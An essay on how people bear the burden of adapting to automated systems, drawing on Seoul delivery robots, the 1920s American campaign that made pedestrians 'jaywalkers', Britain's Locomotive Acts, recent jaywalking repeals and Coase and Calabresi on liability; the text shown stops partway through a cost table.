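# When people have to adapt to automated systems: streets, workplaces and AI agents

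## What it means for people to adapt to a machine

Automated machines now work in many places that people already used, and those people often change what they do to make room. In two districts of Seoul, knee-high robots carry restaurant meals along the pavement. When a pedestrian is in the way, the robot sounds a car horn or plays a polite female voice that announces a delivery and asks to pass. Cheon and Shin (2025), in *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, walked alongside these robots and found that people consistently gave way and that the robots rarely moved first. They call the finding partial because the paper is mainly about their method.

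Stepping aside is a small accommodation, a change that a person or a machine makes so that the two can share a place without harm or obstruction. The burden of accommodation is what the one making the change loses in time, money or freedom, plus any risk, legal duty or blame they take on. In Seoul, the person who steps aside loses a second or two. That person is a bystander, someone who is affected by an automated system but neither runs it nor chose to use it. The customer waiting for lunch and the robot company are not bystanders. The company is the deployer, the person or organisation that puts the system to work among others. A shared space is any pavement, workplace, website or software project that both people and automated systems use.

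Some people criticize the term "bystander". Robotics researchers sometimes write "incidentally copresent persons" instead, but Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2023), in *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, object that people on a street have errands and jobs of their own, and are "incidental" only from the designer's point of view. That seems right, but "bystander" is still useful because it picks out the people who never agreed to the arrangement. The boundary of this group is not always clear, since an employee at a shop counter may not have agreed to the robot deliveries that the owner signed up for.

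### Five forms of the burden

One machine can impose several kinds of burden at once.

- Changing one's behaviour. In an English town, two people walking abreast fell into single file and squeezed past a lamp post to let a delivery robot by, in a video that Pelikan and colleagues recorded.
- Exclusion. Laws against jaywalking, which means crossing a street where or when the rules forbid it, closed much of the roadway to people on foot.
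- Helping or repairing. Passers-by in Tallinn helped delivery robots that were stuck in snow, which, as Han, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Co-design Accessible Public Robots*, note, raises the question of free labour for delivery companies.
- Watching and defending. A shop worker in Seoul told Cheon and Shin (2026), in *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, that if the robot's lid stays shut too long the app keeps beeping and then somebody telephones.
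- Carrying the legal duty or the blame. If the law gives a machine the right of way, a person who fails to move may be the one at fault after a collision.

Measures that relieve people of one burden often create another. A fence around a factory robot, for example, means workers don't have to watch the robot, but it also leaves them less floor space.

### Who changes, who pays, who benefits, who decided

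These four questions apply to every case, and the Seoul robots show how different the answers can be. Pedestrians change their behavior, and so do shop staff, who have to carry the food outside and load it, whereas a human courier would come in and collect it. This takes time and attention from both groups. The company's field operators, who follow the robots on foot, also arrange their working day around the machines, but the company pays them to do so. Customers, the company and some of the shops benefit. Most of the shop owners whom Cheon and Shin interviewed cared more about publicity than sales, and some restaurant staff found a robot less tiring to deal with than a courier in a hurry. The national transport ministry decided to exempt the robots from road traffic regulations for two years, and the municipal governments backed the projects, while pedestrians had a say at most as voters.

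The answers differ partly because the deployer controls the design but the pedestrian has to step aside. The Seoul robots sound their horns almost only at people, and go round dogs, signs and delivery boxes in silence. So they can steer round an obstacle, at least sometimes, and their programming relies on people, unlike boxes, moving when they hear a horn. Cheon and Shin accept that engineering constraints explain some of the pattern, but not all of it.

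The other part is that each person loses very little time, and the losses are spread across many people. About 650,000 commuters and visitors pass through the busier of the two districts each day. If one in a hundred of them lost a single second to a robot, they would lose about 1.8 hours a day in total. A company would have to pay an employee for that much time, but nobody charges it for one lost second.

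The same arithmetic can also support adapting, because 1.8 hours is not much if the robots do something useful. Machines are often slow at adjustments that people make without thinking. Pelikan and colleagues watched scaffolding hold up a delivery robot for a minute, and wheelie bins stop one repeatedly for half a minute or more, where most people on foot would have walked round. A rule that the machine must always adjust would sometimes help people very little and hinder the machine a lot. Moe and Andrews (2026), in *Make Room for Robots*, list possible but unmeasured benefits to the public: deliveries to housebound elderly people, easier movement for people with disabilities, less congestion, and repairs to infrastructure. A person who gives up a second a day and has a housebound parent could reasonably accept that exchange.

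Whether adapting is worthwhile for a person depends a lot on whether that person benefits and can refuse. Some shop owners in Seoul stopped accepting robot orders at busy hours, but pedestrians have no similar way to opt out. Sidestepping a robot also takes an office worker almost no effort but may take considerable effort for someone with a walking frame. Cheon and Shin point out that the robot's smooth passage depends on people being alert enough to notice it and quick enough to move.

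People who work on public robots disagree about how far robots should adapt to the people around them. MassRobotics' *Public-facing robots in shared spaces* argues that in public "the burden of adaptation must fall on the robot", since the people nearby have not opted in and have no training. The World Economic Forum's *How robots and humans can safely share public spaces* (2025) calls the present default, under which robots give way to people except when crossing roads as pedestrians, inadequate for the range of robots now appearing. In a hospital corridor, for example, a robot carrying blood to an operating theatre has a better claim to go first than one carrying sandwiches. The two positions are less opposed than they look. MassRobotics argues from consent and the Forum from the variety of jobs that robots do, and a robot with an urgent job may still be moving among people who never agreed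 to its presence.

### Winner: adapting one's aims

A pedestrian who steps aside for a robot still has the same goals as before. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner described a deeper change, which he called "reverse adaptation": "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means".

Winner thought that people in modern life rarely use technology as a tool in the ordinary sense, chosen to suit an aim and judged by how well it serves that aim. Large technical systems are too big for one person to follow from design to result, so most people meet them at a single point, usually as consumers, and have no say in their goals. People who work inside such a system take on its pace and discipline. Reverse adaptation begins when they carry its standards, above all efficiency and speed, into parts of life where those standards once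 seemed out of place.

One of his examples is the speed-reading course, which reduces reading to information taken in per minute. A more serious example is the machine-scored school test, which can record only what fits into pencil-marked squares. Pupils therefore practise what the test records. The test was meant to measure education, but it had begun to change what people wanted from it. An official of the testing organisation passed on a warning from teachers that schools would stop requiring writing if the test left it out.

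Winner then applied the idea to whole industries. A large technical system depends on suppliers, customers and regulators, and each of them can disrupt it, so the organisations that run it try to control them. They buy their suppliers or bind them with long contracts. Railways, oil companies and utilities gained influence over the agencies that were supposed to regulate them. The deployer may therefore have had a lot of influence over a rule that looks like the public's choice.

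Despite what his book's title suggests, Winner did not think that technology had become separate from human motives. He wrote that the problem of control does not mean that "the car literally drives itself", though engineers have since built cars that do. In a response to one of Winner's lectures, Nordmann observes that current discussion of autonomous vehicles is all about who is responsible, while Winner's concern was the loss of human freedom.

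The weakness in Winner's case is that it is hard to test. It rests on examples and on other theorists, chiefly the French sociologist Jacques Ellul. Someone who comes to enjoy reading fast may have absorbed the standards of a machine, or may just like reading fast. But if Winner was even partly right, a survey that finds people content with a machine ten years after its arrival is weak evidence that the original trade-off was a good one, because the machine may have helped to shape what they now want. Behaviour is no more reliable as evidence. Pelikan and colleagues warn that accommodation does not imply acceptance, and one of their videos shows a window cleaner who stops work to make room for a robot, tells it to hurry up and gives it a little kick.

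### Floridi: adapting the surroundings

People can also rebuild a place around a machine. In industrial robotics, the "envelope" is the three-dimensional space within which a robot can work. The philosopher Luciano Floridi used the word as a verb in *Children of the Fourth Revolution* (2011), arguing that people had been "enveloping the world for decades" without fully realising it. He argued that drones and driverless vehicles were getting around more easily because their surroundings had come to suit their limited abilities, which explained the improvement without any need for a breakthrough in machine intelligence.

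Floridi (2019), in *What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be*, explained why machines work better when their setting is changed to suit them. He distinguished a task's complexity, which is the amount of computation it takes in steps and memory, from its difficulty, which is the amount of skill it takes, such as fine control of the fingers. Tying shoelaces is difficult but not complex, washing dishes is complex but not difficult, and ironing a shirt is both. Machines handle complexity well and difficulty badly, so engineers do best when they change the setting to replace difficulty with complexity. For example, instead of an android that washes dishes at a sink, they build a dishwasher, a waterproof box in which the job no longer requires hands. Amazon applies the same principle to whole buildings by designing its warehouses to suit the robots that move the shelves.

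Floridi wrote that the more capable a machine is, the less enveloping it needs. In 2019 he expected driverless cars to become commonplace only once people had enveloped the environment around them. He thought a driverless airport shuttle was plausible, but a driverless school bus in his village most unlikely. Robotaxis, driverless cars that carry paying passengers, now operate in ordinary city traffic, so driverless cars need somewhat less enveloping than he expected, which is consistent with his principle. The delivery robots that Pelikan and colleagues followed still depend on enveloping, since they run only inside a mapped area with a set boundary.

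The opposite approach is to build humanoid robots. Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanoid Factors* that a robot of human size and shape can use existing doors, stairs and tools, so owners can put it to work without extensive rebuilding. Buildings would then need less adapting, but people may have to adapt more. The paper expects humans and humanoids to learn each other's abilities and limits over time. People also have to learn when not to trust a humanoid because, the paper warns, its human shape leads them to credit it with understanding it may lack.

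Who bears the burden of enveloping depends a lot on where the envelope is. A company that redesigns its own warehouse pays for the work and owns the result, even if its employees have to live with the layout. Enveloping a street changes a place that the deployer does not own, for people who did not order the machine. Floridi saw the danger that people would have to adjust to their technologies because that was "the best, or sometimes the only, way to make things work". He thought this tolerable when little was at stake, or as a stopgap until a better design came along. The stopgap is doubtful because, if Winner was right, people's aims shift while they wait, and there may be little demand for the better design by the time it is possible.

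### What each kind of evidence can show

Historical records, such as ordinances, newspapers and trade association papers, show how a rule arose and who pressed for it. They are the best source on who decided, but they cannot show what would have happened under a different rule. Experiments can isolate causes. For example, a researcher can vary only whether a car slows down and see whether people cross sooner, although volunteers in a simulator are in no danger when they step out. Liability theory and mathematical models work out what follows from stated assumptions, so their conclusions are only as reliable as those assumptions.

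Observation shows what people do every day, including acts too slight for anyone to think of mentioning in a survey. But observational studies are usually small. Pelikan and colleagues worked from about twelve hours of video from two English towns, which is enough to show how people make way for a robot but far too little to show how often they do it across a country. Incident reports describe single events in detail, but only those that somebody noticed and chose to report.

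Injury and crash statistics cover many people, but they record only harm. They leave out the inconvenience to people who waited, took another route or stepped off the kerb to avoid a machine. A machine can therefore have an excellent safety record partly because people keep out of its way.

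## Historical records of how pedestrians lost the street

People in American cities adapted to the car between about 1900 and 1930, and they left unusually full records of the change. At first, anyone could walk in the roadway, children played there, and a driver who hit somebody was usually blamed. By the end of the period, most city people accepted that busy streets were for vehicles except at crossings, and that anyone who stepped into the road elsewhere was a jaywalker. The fullest account is by Peter Norton, a historian at the University of Virginia, who drew on newspapers, court rulings, trade journals and the proceedings of safety congresses. In *Street Rivals* (2007), he argues that engineers could not rebuild streets for cars until people had changed their minds about what a street was for, and that businesses with a stake in cars set out to change them.

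### Custom, courts and speed limits

In 1920 Bessie Buckley, a Milwaukee schoolteacher, asked her newspaper whether streets were for "commercial and pleasure traffic alone". By "pleasure traffic" she meant private cars. Most city people then would have said no, because they saw the street as a public place, open to anyone who did not endanger or obstruct others. In *The Modern Moloch*, an episode of the radio programme 99% Invisible, Norton compares the street of that time to a city park today, where people get by on shared understandings and very few rules.

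Courts mostly sided with pedestrians. In 1913 a Chicago judge ruled that the streets belonged to the city, "not to the automobilists", and in 1921 another Illinois judge struck down Joliet's rule that pedestrians must cross at right angles or on crosswalks. In 1923 a New York traffic judge said that driving was a privilege the state could withdraw, according to Norton's *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders*. Juries went further, and a safety expert complained that the average juryman made the car's owner pay no matter who had caused the accident.

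Speed limits also put the burden on the driver. In 1906 the median state speed limit for cities was ten miles per hour, and by 1919 Indiana had raised its limit only from eight to ten. A car held to the pace of a horse lost most of what made it worth buying. Norton therefore describes the early car as a misuser of the street even when its owner drove it as the maker intended.

Pedestrians' rights were never quite as complete as the court rulings suggest. Minneapolis and Boston had ordinances on walking by 1910, though Norton told Hill (2025), in *Walk, don't walk, actually just don't walk*, that police hardly enforced them. In 1917, Cincinnati limited cars to 8 miles per hour downtown and 15 in residential areas, and in return required pedestrians to keep to the pavements and crosswalks. Drivers generally ignored the speed limits. Whatever the law was, a driver could clear the road by not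 stopping, so people learned to look both ways and told their children to do the same. Pedestrians had already learned some of this from streetcars before 1900.

Norton estimates that traffic accidents killed probably well over 210,000 Americans from 1920 to 1929, three or four times as many as in the decade before. In cities, about three in four of the dead were pedestrians. A University of Virginia press release (2006) applied that share to the whole country, but Norton's article gives it only for cities. Bereaved parents dedicated public monuments to children killed in the streets, and a St. Louis newspaper drew the car as Moloch, a god to whom people sacrificed their children.

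### The Cincinnati vote of 1923

Since drivers ignored speed limits, some people wanted to build the limit into the car. About 42,000 people in Cincinnati, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for an ordinance requiring every car to have a governor, a device that would shut off the engine at 25 miles per hour. The whole burden of adapting would have fallen on the car and its owner. When the magazine *American City* surveyed police chiefs, 318 favoured governors and 161 opposed them, although the limits they proposed averaged about 35 miles per hour.

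Cincinnati voters rejected the ordinance requiring speed governors on cars by 92,427 to 14,012, according to Cincinnati Magazine's *How Automobiles Chased Cincinnati's Pedestrians Onto the Sidewalks*. Opponents raised $7,365.50 from 2,200 donors, some of them large corporations. Supporters raised $1,392.66, all of it from one manufacturer, Walter Pentlarge, who had hit a four-year-old boy with his car in 1915. Full-page advertisements warned that the ordinance would build a wall around the city, because visitors' cars would need governors too. Opponents also had a good technical objection: a driver could still shift into neutral and coast downhill as fast as the wheels would turn.

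Three times as many people signed the petitions as voted for the ordinance. Signing takes little effort, and Norton told 99% Invisible that he can't swear all the signatures were real. The opponents' money must have helped, but it probably doesn't explain a margin of more than six to one, especially since the Academy of Medicine and the Central Labor Council had sided with the Chamber of Commerce. It seems more likely that many people who were angry with drivers did not want to slow down every car. A 1923 New Zealand newspaper report, preserved in the Papers Past archive, describes a Detroit judge who sent speeders to prison, ignored warnings that he would lose his post over it, and won re-election to loud cheers. The report is second-hand, but it is consistent with a public that wanted reckless drivers punished and did not oppose cars.

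The car trade won the vote easily but was still alarmed. Until then, car makers, dealers and motor clubs had usually supported local safety campaigns, even though the campaigns tended to blame drivers. A slump in sales in 1923 and 1924 gave them another reason to worry about their future in cities. By the mid-1920s they were calling themselves "motordom" and had concluded that winning individual votes was not enough, because people would keep proposing restrictions as long as the public saw the car as an intruder.

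In *Fighting Traffic*, Norton (2008) describes how motordom, the organized motoring interests, argued that street use should be judged by a new standard, freedom. Parents had judged it by justice, police by order, and traffic engineers by how efficiently vehicles used street space. Private cars did badly by all three standards. Under the new one, a low speed limit looked like oppression, and an engineer who favoured streetcars because they carried more people seemed to be interfering with the market.

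### Moving responsibility to people on foot

Factory owners had already faced a similar problem. New workmen's compensation laws made them responsible for workplace accidents, and safety posters shifted some of that responsibility back to the workers. The posters featured Otto Nobetter, a fictional factory hand who maimed himself every week through carelessness. Norton thinks motordom needed a similar figure for the street and found one in the jaywalker, "jay" being slang for a country bumpkin. The parallel is Norton's own, and none of the car men he quotes mentions Otto. But the National Safety Council, which printed such posters for factories, also organised safety weeks in cities, so the idea had an obvious way to spread from factories to streets.

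Safety weeks were at first bad publicity for cars. Parade floats showed cars as demons, and posters showed mothers holding dead children. The same events also mocked careless walkers, and did so more over time. In Syracuse in 1913, a man in a Santa Claus suit denounced "jay walkers" through a megaphone. In San Francisco in 1920, organisers pulled pedestrians into mock outdoor courtrooms and lectured them in front of a crowd. In a New York parade, a slow Model T repeatedly bumped into a clown playing a jaywalker.

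In 1921, Boy Scouts in Grand Rapids, Michigan, handed out cards telling people that they had just been jaywalking and that cutting corners had been "permissible when traffic was horse-drawn" but was now dangerous. A local paper estimated that thousands of people had learned the word that week. In New York City in 1923, the Scouts' cards numbered 600,000. Some people resented the campaign, and one Michigan couple crossed everywhere except at the crosswalks and collected about 15 warning cards.

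Popular histories sometimes get the order of events wrong. *Kansas City invented the crime of ‘jaywalking’* (2026), a history by the public radio station KCUR, presents the Scouts as part of motordom's campaign after the Cincinnati vote, yet it also quotes a Kansas City newspaper on Scouts correcting pedestrians in May 1917. Most of the clowns, cards and mock trials that Norton describes also came before the vote. Safety councils, a Kiwanis club and New York's Bureau of Public Safety ran many of them. Motor clubs took part and had influence, but safety reformers had begun these efforts, often simply because they wanted fewer people to die.

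But the industry itself created the accident-news service. In 1924 George Graham of the National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented every major car maker except Ford, arranged to send blank accident forms to newspapers. Reporters filled them in and sent them back. The Chamber then decided who had been at fault and sent the papers ready-made statistics, with safety advice. Before the first completed forms arrived, Graham was already saying that pedestrians were at fault in most accidents.

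Within months, people noticed a change in newspaper coverage. Bruce Cobb, the magistrate of New York's traffic court, wrote in November 1924 that it had become fashionable to blame jaywalking for 70 to 90 per cent of all accidents. He suspected "a smoke screen, to hide motordom's own shortcomings". Meanwhile, the Chicago Motor Club was running advertisements in the *Chicago Tribune* saying that reckless pedestrians caused almost 90 per cent of collisions between cars and people.

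Motordom also went into the schools, where the American Automobile Association was the leading safety educator by the late 1920s. In Detroit, 1,300 children watched the 1925 trial of a twelve-year-old accused of jaywalking. The student jury found him guilty and made him wash blackboards for a week.

### The Los Angeles code of 1925

Laws alone had not changed how pedestrians used the street. Kansas City passed an ordinance in 1911 that confined pedestrians to the crosswalks, and its police made their first arrest the following January. By one report, women who were told to get out of the road used their parasols against the officers, and the police relaxed enforcement. In Los Angeles, people ignored both the police department's rules and the "jay walking" signs the Automobile Club of Southern California had paid for.

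In 1922 the club joined other groups in the Los Angeles Traffic Commission. The electric railways had seats on it, but car interests dominated, and the commission's president, Paul Hoffman, was Studebaker's top salesman in the region. In July 1924 the commission hired Miller McClintock, a 29-year-old who was finishing a doctorate at Harvard, to solve the traffic problem. McClintock wrote a traffic code and said openly that the old common-law rule, under which everyone had equal rights in all parts of the roadway, would have to give way to modern transport. The city council approved the code in November (over the mayor's veto, according to KCUR), and it took effect on 24 January 1925.

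Pedestrians downtown now had to cross at crosswalks and obey the signals or risk a fine. Where there was no signal, they could raise a hand to stop traffic. This was the main concession to pedestrians, but it was nearly worthless. The *Los Angeles Times* remarked that nobody was hurt using it because "no pedestrian believed" that the cars would stop.

The new part was how the city introduced the code. The automobile club persuaded the city to delay enforcement and used the time for publicity. Every radio station in Los Angeles broadcast talks on the rules each night for a week. As the club's E. B. Lefferts put it, "the radio audience had no escape". When enforcement began, the police mostly blew whistles instead of issuing fines. Offenders went back to the kerb in front of an amused crowd, which learned the rule too. Avoiding arrests also helped the club because judges could not rule that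 the code broke the common law if no cases reached them. The police became stricter after some months. By the winter of 1925–26, a visiting Chicago reporter found pedestrians obeying the signals and police arresting those who didn't.

Lefferts's club also proposed a public bond issue to pay for tunnels under the streets near schools. Voters approved it, and the club chose the first forty sites. The tunnels were a form of separation, which prevents harm by keeping people and machines apart. They protected the children and, in Lefferts's words, "expedited vehicular movement".

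Lefferts promoted these methods at national conventions, and car interests spread them in the late 1920s with the backing of the federal Department of Commerce. By 1927 a version of the Los Angeles code was the national model ordinance. People did not obey it perfectly anywhere, and even in Los Angeles, Norton writes, most still crossed wherever they thought they safely could.

### The word "jaywalker"

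The word "jaywalker" was in print by 1905. Many writers say that the car industry invented it, and Tranter (2025), in *The car made pedestrians second-class citizens*, a newspaper column that draws a disputed lesson from this history for driverless cars, dates the invention to the 1920s. But the Oxford English Dictionary's first example was from 1917, and Norton found seven earlier ones from 1909 to 1916. Shapiro (2014), in *Antedating of "Jaywalker"*, found the 1905 example in a letter in the *Kansas City Star* of 20 October. Its writer wanted people on foot to keep to the right, as drivers were learning to do.

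According to Merriam-Webster's *Why Jaywalking is Called Jaywalking*, the word was modeled on the slightly older "jay-driver", somebody who drove on the wrong side of the road. The first jaywalkers were a nuisance to other walkers. In a 1911 cartoon, the earliest known picture of jaywalkers, they wander about and stop to look at street sellers while other people try to get past. Drivers were using the word by 1909, when the *Chicago Tribune* reported chauffeurs complaining that their joyriding would hurt nobody if there were less jaywalking. The word was insulting enough that in 1915 the *New York Times* objected to a police commissioner's use of it, calling it "a truly shocking name".

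Motordom spread one meaning of the word "jaywalk". Norton searched five large newspapers, including the *Chicago Tribune* and the *Los Angeles Times*, and found 119 articles that used some form of the word in all the years up to 1922, and 124 uses in 1924 alone. The rise is sharp, but 124 uses in a year is only about two a month for each paper. Norton believes that many more articles blamed pedestrians without using the word, though he doesn't count those. The figures also don't show who put the word into the papers. Some of the *Tribune*'s uses may have come from the Chicago Motor Club's paid notices, one of which ended "Don't jay walk".

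Pedestrians tried to answer "jaywalker" with "jay driver", which the *Washington Post* and a Washington traffic official both took up, but it never caught on. Norton says it failed partly because nobody as powerful as motordom backed it, and partly because it didn't fit, since people thought of bad drivers as selfish or cruel, not as simpletons. The second reason may be the better one. In 1922 the American Automobile Association paid $25 for "flivverboob", a new insult for reckless drivers. The association did little to promote the word, which soon disappeared.

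### Motordom or the public?

The historian Scott Bottles gives a different explanation of why cars took over. In his book on Los Angeles, which Norton quotes, he concludes that "the public decided" to make driving easier as an alternative to mass transit. *Bad Rail Service Began L.A.'s Auto Obsession* (Bottles, 1987) describes people fed up with railway companies that ran too few rail cars and bribed officials. When the city council banned parking downtown in 1920, public protest and economic pressure forced it to give up the ban. Bottles argues that most people wanted to help cars move and had freely chosen the car long before any company linked to General Motors bought a streetcar line.

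There is good evidence that people wanted cars. Vehicle registrations in Los Angeles quadrupled between 1914 and 1922, according to Metro Library Knowledge Hub's *The rise of cars in Los Angeles*, and all of that growth came before the traffic code. An article on the history site Bunk describes how some women chose to drive downtown because they were sexually harassed on the trolleys. The parking ban affected women most, since they were expected to do the family's shopping.

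Bottles and Norton partly answer different questions. Bottles asks why people gave up the streetcar, and Norton asks how they lost the right to walk in the road. A Los Angeles family could buy a car to escape a bad streetcar line and still want its children to be able to play outside. Norton also points out that most city families still had no car around 1930, so rising car sales do not show what the majority wanted.

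Norton goes further in *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders*, claiming that the change was not "the choice of a democratic majority". The Cincinnati result is some evidence against that claim. About 87 per cent of voters there rejected a device that would have slowed cars down, even though most families in the city presumably had no car. They were voting on the device, not on who could cross the road, and only one side had much money. Still, the vote was one of the few times anyone asked the public directly.

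Norton is more careful about whether advertising influenced the newspapers. The *Cincinnati Enquirer* and the *Los Angeles Times* carried a lot of car advertising and were friendly to cars, but he says in a footnote that nobody can prove the advertising caused the friendliness, and that in Los Angeles the coverage may have fairly reflected what readers thought. Lefferts himself said that it wasn't particularly hard to sell pedestrian control to a population that was already "motor-minded". The evidence of pressure from advertisers is better in Chicago. Roy Chapin of the Hudson Motor Company recalled that when the *Tribune* refused to name makes of car in its columns in about 1910, the dealers all withdrew their advertising, and the paper soon "promised to do almost anything" to get it back.

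The archives document what people intended better than what they achieved. Graham's speeches show that he wanted newspapers to blame pedestrians and had decided on that answer in advance, and Lefferts's show that he used ridicule deliberately. But much of the evidence that ridicule worked also comes from Lefferts, who was promoting his method to other cities. No city offers an obvious comparison, because cars, deaths and safety weeks were increasing almost everywhere at the same time. Access to the records also depends on who keeps them. The American Automobile Association gave Norton free access to its library in 1994, but when he asked again in 2005, he met with a refusal and doubts about whether the library existed.

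Fast cars would probably have driven most people out of busy roads even without the campaign's clowns and cards. They were already doing so in 1910, when the law favoured pedestrians. The campaign probably had more effect on who carried the legal duty and the blame. Fear could keep pedestrians off the road, but cities needed new rules to put them at fault when a car hit them, and records in Los Angeles show who paid to have those rules written. Kansas City's much earlier ordinance also suggests that legal blame was the main concern. Norton told KCUR that automobile clubs, which represented drivers, dealers and insurers, were anxious because judges held a driver liable whenever a pedestrian had walked out into the street.

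### Britain's Locomotive Acts

Britain, by contrast, at first made vehicles adapt to other road users. The Locomotive Act of 1865 limited self-propelled road vehicles, then steam engines, to four miles per hour in the country and two in towns. Each needed a crew of at least three, paid by the owner. One of them had to walk at least sixty yards ahead with a red flag, warn riders and drivers of horses, and signal the driver of the engine when it had to stop.

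Parliament relaxed the rule in stages. In 1878 it cut the distance to twenty yards and dropped the flag. In 1896 it freed vehicles under three tons from the walking attendant and allowed them up to fourteen miles per hour, which regulators reduced to twelve. For about thirty years, the law had made the machine do nearly all of the adapting, which was possible because few people owned such machines or wanted to. The Acts also had the same weakness as Indiana's eight-mile-per-hour limit, because they kept people safe by removing most of the reason to have the vehicle.

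As Tranter notes, Britain has no jaywalking offence, and people may cross ordinary roads where they like. Cars still came to dominate its main streets, so a jaywalking ban was not necessary for cars to take over the road. A ban did, however, determine whether police could stop someone for walking across it.

### Repeal and unequal enforcement

Since 2021 several American states and cities have loosened their jaywalking laws. Virginia made jaywalking a secondary offence, so police can't stop someone for it alone. Kansas City, which had been the first to enforce such a law in earnest, removed the offence from its code in May 2021, according to KCUR's *Free to jaywalk* (2026). Nevada decriminalised it the same year and Denver in January 2023. California kept its rules, but since January 2023 an officer may stop a pedestrian only if a reasonably careful person would see an immediate danger of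 a collision, according to the San Diego Police Department's *"Freedom to Walk Act" Updates to Vehicle Code* (2022). New York City went furthest, with a law that lets people cross at any point and against the signals, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 346* (2024). It became law in October 2024 and took effect in 2025.

The main argument for repeal was that police enforced the laws unequally. New York City Council's *Decriminalizing Everyday Behavior* reports that police issued only 867 jaywalking summonses in 2024, in a city of more than eight million people where crossing against the light is routine. Black people received 62 per cent of them and Hispanic people 31 per cent, although the two groups together make up about half of the population. The California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 2147 Analysis* (2022) cites stop data from four large police agencies for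 2018 to 2020, in which Black residents were between 3 and 4.3 times as likely as white residents to be stopped for jaywalking. The stop data are official, but the committee took the calculation from the website of a cycling group that was sponsoring the bill. In Kansas City's court records, a much smaller sample, Black residents received 65 per cent of about 123 tickets, although they are less than 30 per cent of the population.

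Ticket counts don't show how often each group jaywalks, so they can't fully separate biased policing from other causes. The California bill's author suggested that people in poorer neighbourhoods may cross mid-block more often because they have little choice, since crosswalks there tend to be farther apart and some of these neighbourhoods have no pavements. That could explain part of the gap, but behaviour would have to differ enormously between groups to explain New York's 93 per cent, and the Council found no evidence that it did.

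Opponents of repeal cited safety reasons. Margaret Forgione of New York's transport department told the Council that it is better for everyone on the road if pedestrians cross at the expected time and place, as Streetsblog's *New York City Wants to Keep Jaywalking Illegal for Pedestrians' Own Good* (2024) reported. California's governor vetoed a broader bill in 2021, citing state records in which 63 per cent of fatal pedestrian crashes resulted from pedestrians acting against traffic controls or safety laws. Such a figure depends partly on the law itself, because if crossing between two signals is illegal, a death there is likely to count against the pedestrian, however fast the driver was going. Cobb had complained in 1924 that accident figures were "a matter of the viewpoint of the statistician". The governor may still have been right about the danger, because drivers are less ready for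 someone who appears in the middle of a block, whether or not crossing there is legal.

The tickets are harder to defend as a safety measure. Only 47 of New York's 77 police precincts issued any jaywalking summonses in 2023. Five precincts were in the top quarter for summonses but the bottom quarter for pedestrian crashes. The Council's report finds little evidence that decriminalising jaywalking makes walking more dangerous.

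California's reform removed only part of the burden that cities had placed on walkers a century earlier. Police there can no longer ticket people for crossing mid-block unless a collision is imminent. But the Vehicle Code still requires pedestrians crossing mid-block to yield to any car near enough to be an immediate hazard, and the new law expressly preserves their duty to take care.

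## Liability theory on who should take precautions

In California, drivers and pedestrians both have a legal duty to take care, and when they collide, a court may have to decide which of them pays. Lawyers and economists have argued since at least 1960 about how to divide such duties between people who run dangerous machines and people who happen to be near them. Deciding who should take precautions is separate from deciding who should pay for the accidents that happen anyway, and the same person need not do both.

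Courts mainly use two rules when an injured person claims compensation. Under negligence, the person who caused the harm pays only if they failed to take due care, meaning the care a court considers reasonable. Under strict liability, they pay however careful they were. A driver who kept to the limit, watched the road and still hit a child would owe nothing under negligence but full compensation under strict liability. Either rule can include a defence of contributory negligence, which traditionally left careless victims with nothing, though many courts now reduce the award instead.

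### Coase: harm takes two parties

The economist Ronald Coase argued that restraining a business that harms its neighbours also harms the owner. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), he wrote that the problem is "to avoid the more serious harm". He therefore thought the usual question, how to restrain the business, was the wrong one.

One of Coase's examples was an English case from 1879. A London confectioner had used a large mortar and pestle in the same spot for more than sixty years. A neighbouring doctor then added a consulting room next to the shop's kitchen, but could not hear his patients' chests over the noise. The court ordered the confectioner to stop. Coase pointed out that the mortar would have disturbed nobody if the doctor had built somewhere else, so both men had caused the damage.

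He also argued that if bargaining cost nothing, the ruling would determine whether the confectioner or the doctor paid, but not whether the machinery ran. If the confectioner gained more from running it than the doctor lost from the noise, he could pay the doctor to put up with it. If the doctor lost more and the court had ruled against him, he could pay the confectioner to stop.

But bargaining takes time and money, and Coase called the assumption that it doesn't "very unrealistic". People have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. Two neighbours might manage that, but a robot company can't negotiate with every pedestrian its robots meet, so the law's initial arrangement will probably last.

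Coase rejected any fixed rule about whether the victim or the party causing the harm should adapt. He used the example of a railway whose engines throw sparks onto crops. One train a day provides transport worth $150 a year, costs $50 to run and burns $60 worth of crops. A second daily train adds $100 of transport, $50 of running costs and $60 of burnt crops. A railway that doesn't have to pay for the crops will run both trains, even though the second train's running costs and crop damage exceed the value of its transport by $10.

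Farmers will also respond if the railway is liable for the crops it burns. They get the market price whether they sell a crop or the railway burns it, so they have no reason to leave the land beside the track empty. If they plant it and the losses double, even a single train costs the railway $50 to run and $120 in compensation. That is more than the $150 it brings in, so the railway closes. On Coase's figures, total production is then $20 a year lower than if the railway had paid nothing and run two trains. He added that different figures would give the opposite result.

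The example assumes that farmers don't mind whether they sell their crop or are compensated for losing it in a fire. But people don't want to be hit by a car even if somebody else will pay the hospital bill, so compensation is much less likely to make pedestrians careless than to make farmers plant beside a railway line.

Coase also noticed that English railways didn't have to pay for such fires because Parliament had authorised their engines. A railway without that authority had to pay. The railways' exemption was a government decision, as was the Seoul robots' exemption from traffic regulations, though both seemed like the normal state of affairs.

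### Calabresi: the cheapest cost avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi, a Yale law professor and later a federal judge, proposed placing accident costs on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who can prevent the accident at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Calabresi wanted to minimise the cost of accidents plus the cost of avoiding them, so he accepted that some accidents would cost too much to prevent. Coleman, in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, calls Calabresi's book the most important on the theory of accident law in fifty years.

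In an invented example, a delivery machine and a walker use the same path. If neither takes care, the expected harm (the possible losses multiplied by their probability) is 100. Care by the walker alone costs 10 and cuts the harm to 60. Care by the machine alone cuts it to 20, and care by both cuts it to 15. The totals of care costs and expected harm depend on whether the machine's care costs 30 or 60.

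| Who takes care | Harm that remains | Total cost if machine care costs 30 | Total cost if machine care costs 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Walker only | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| Machine only | 20 | 50 | 80 |
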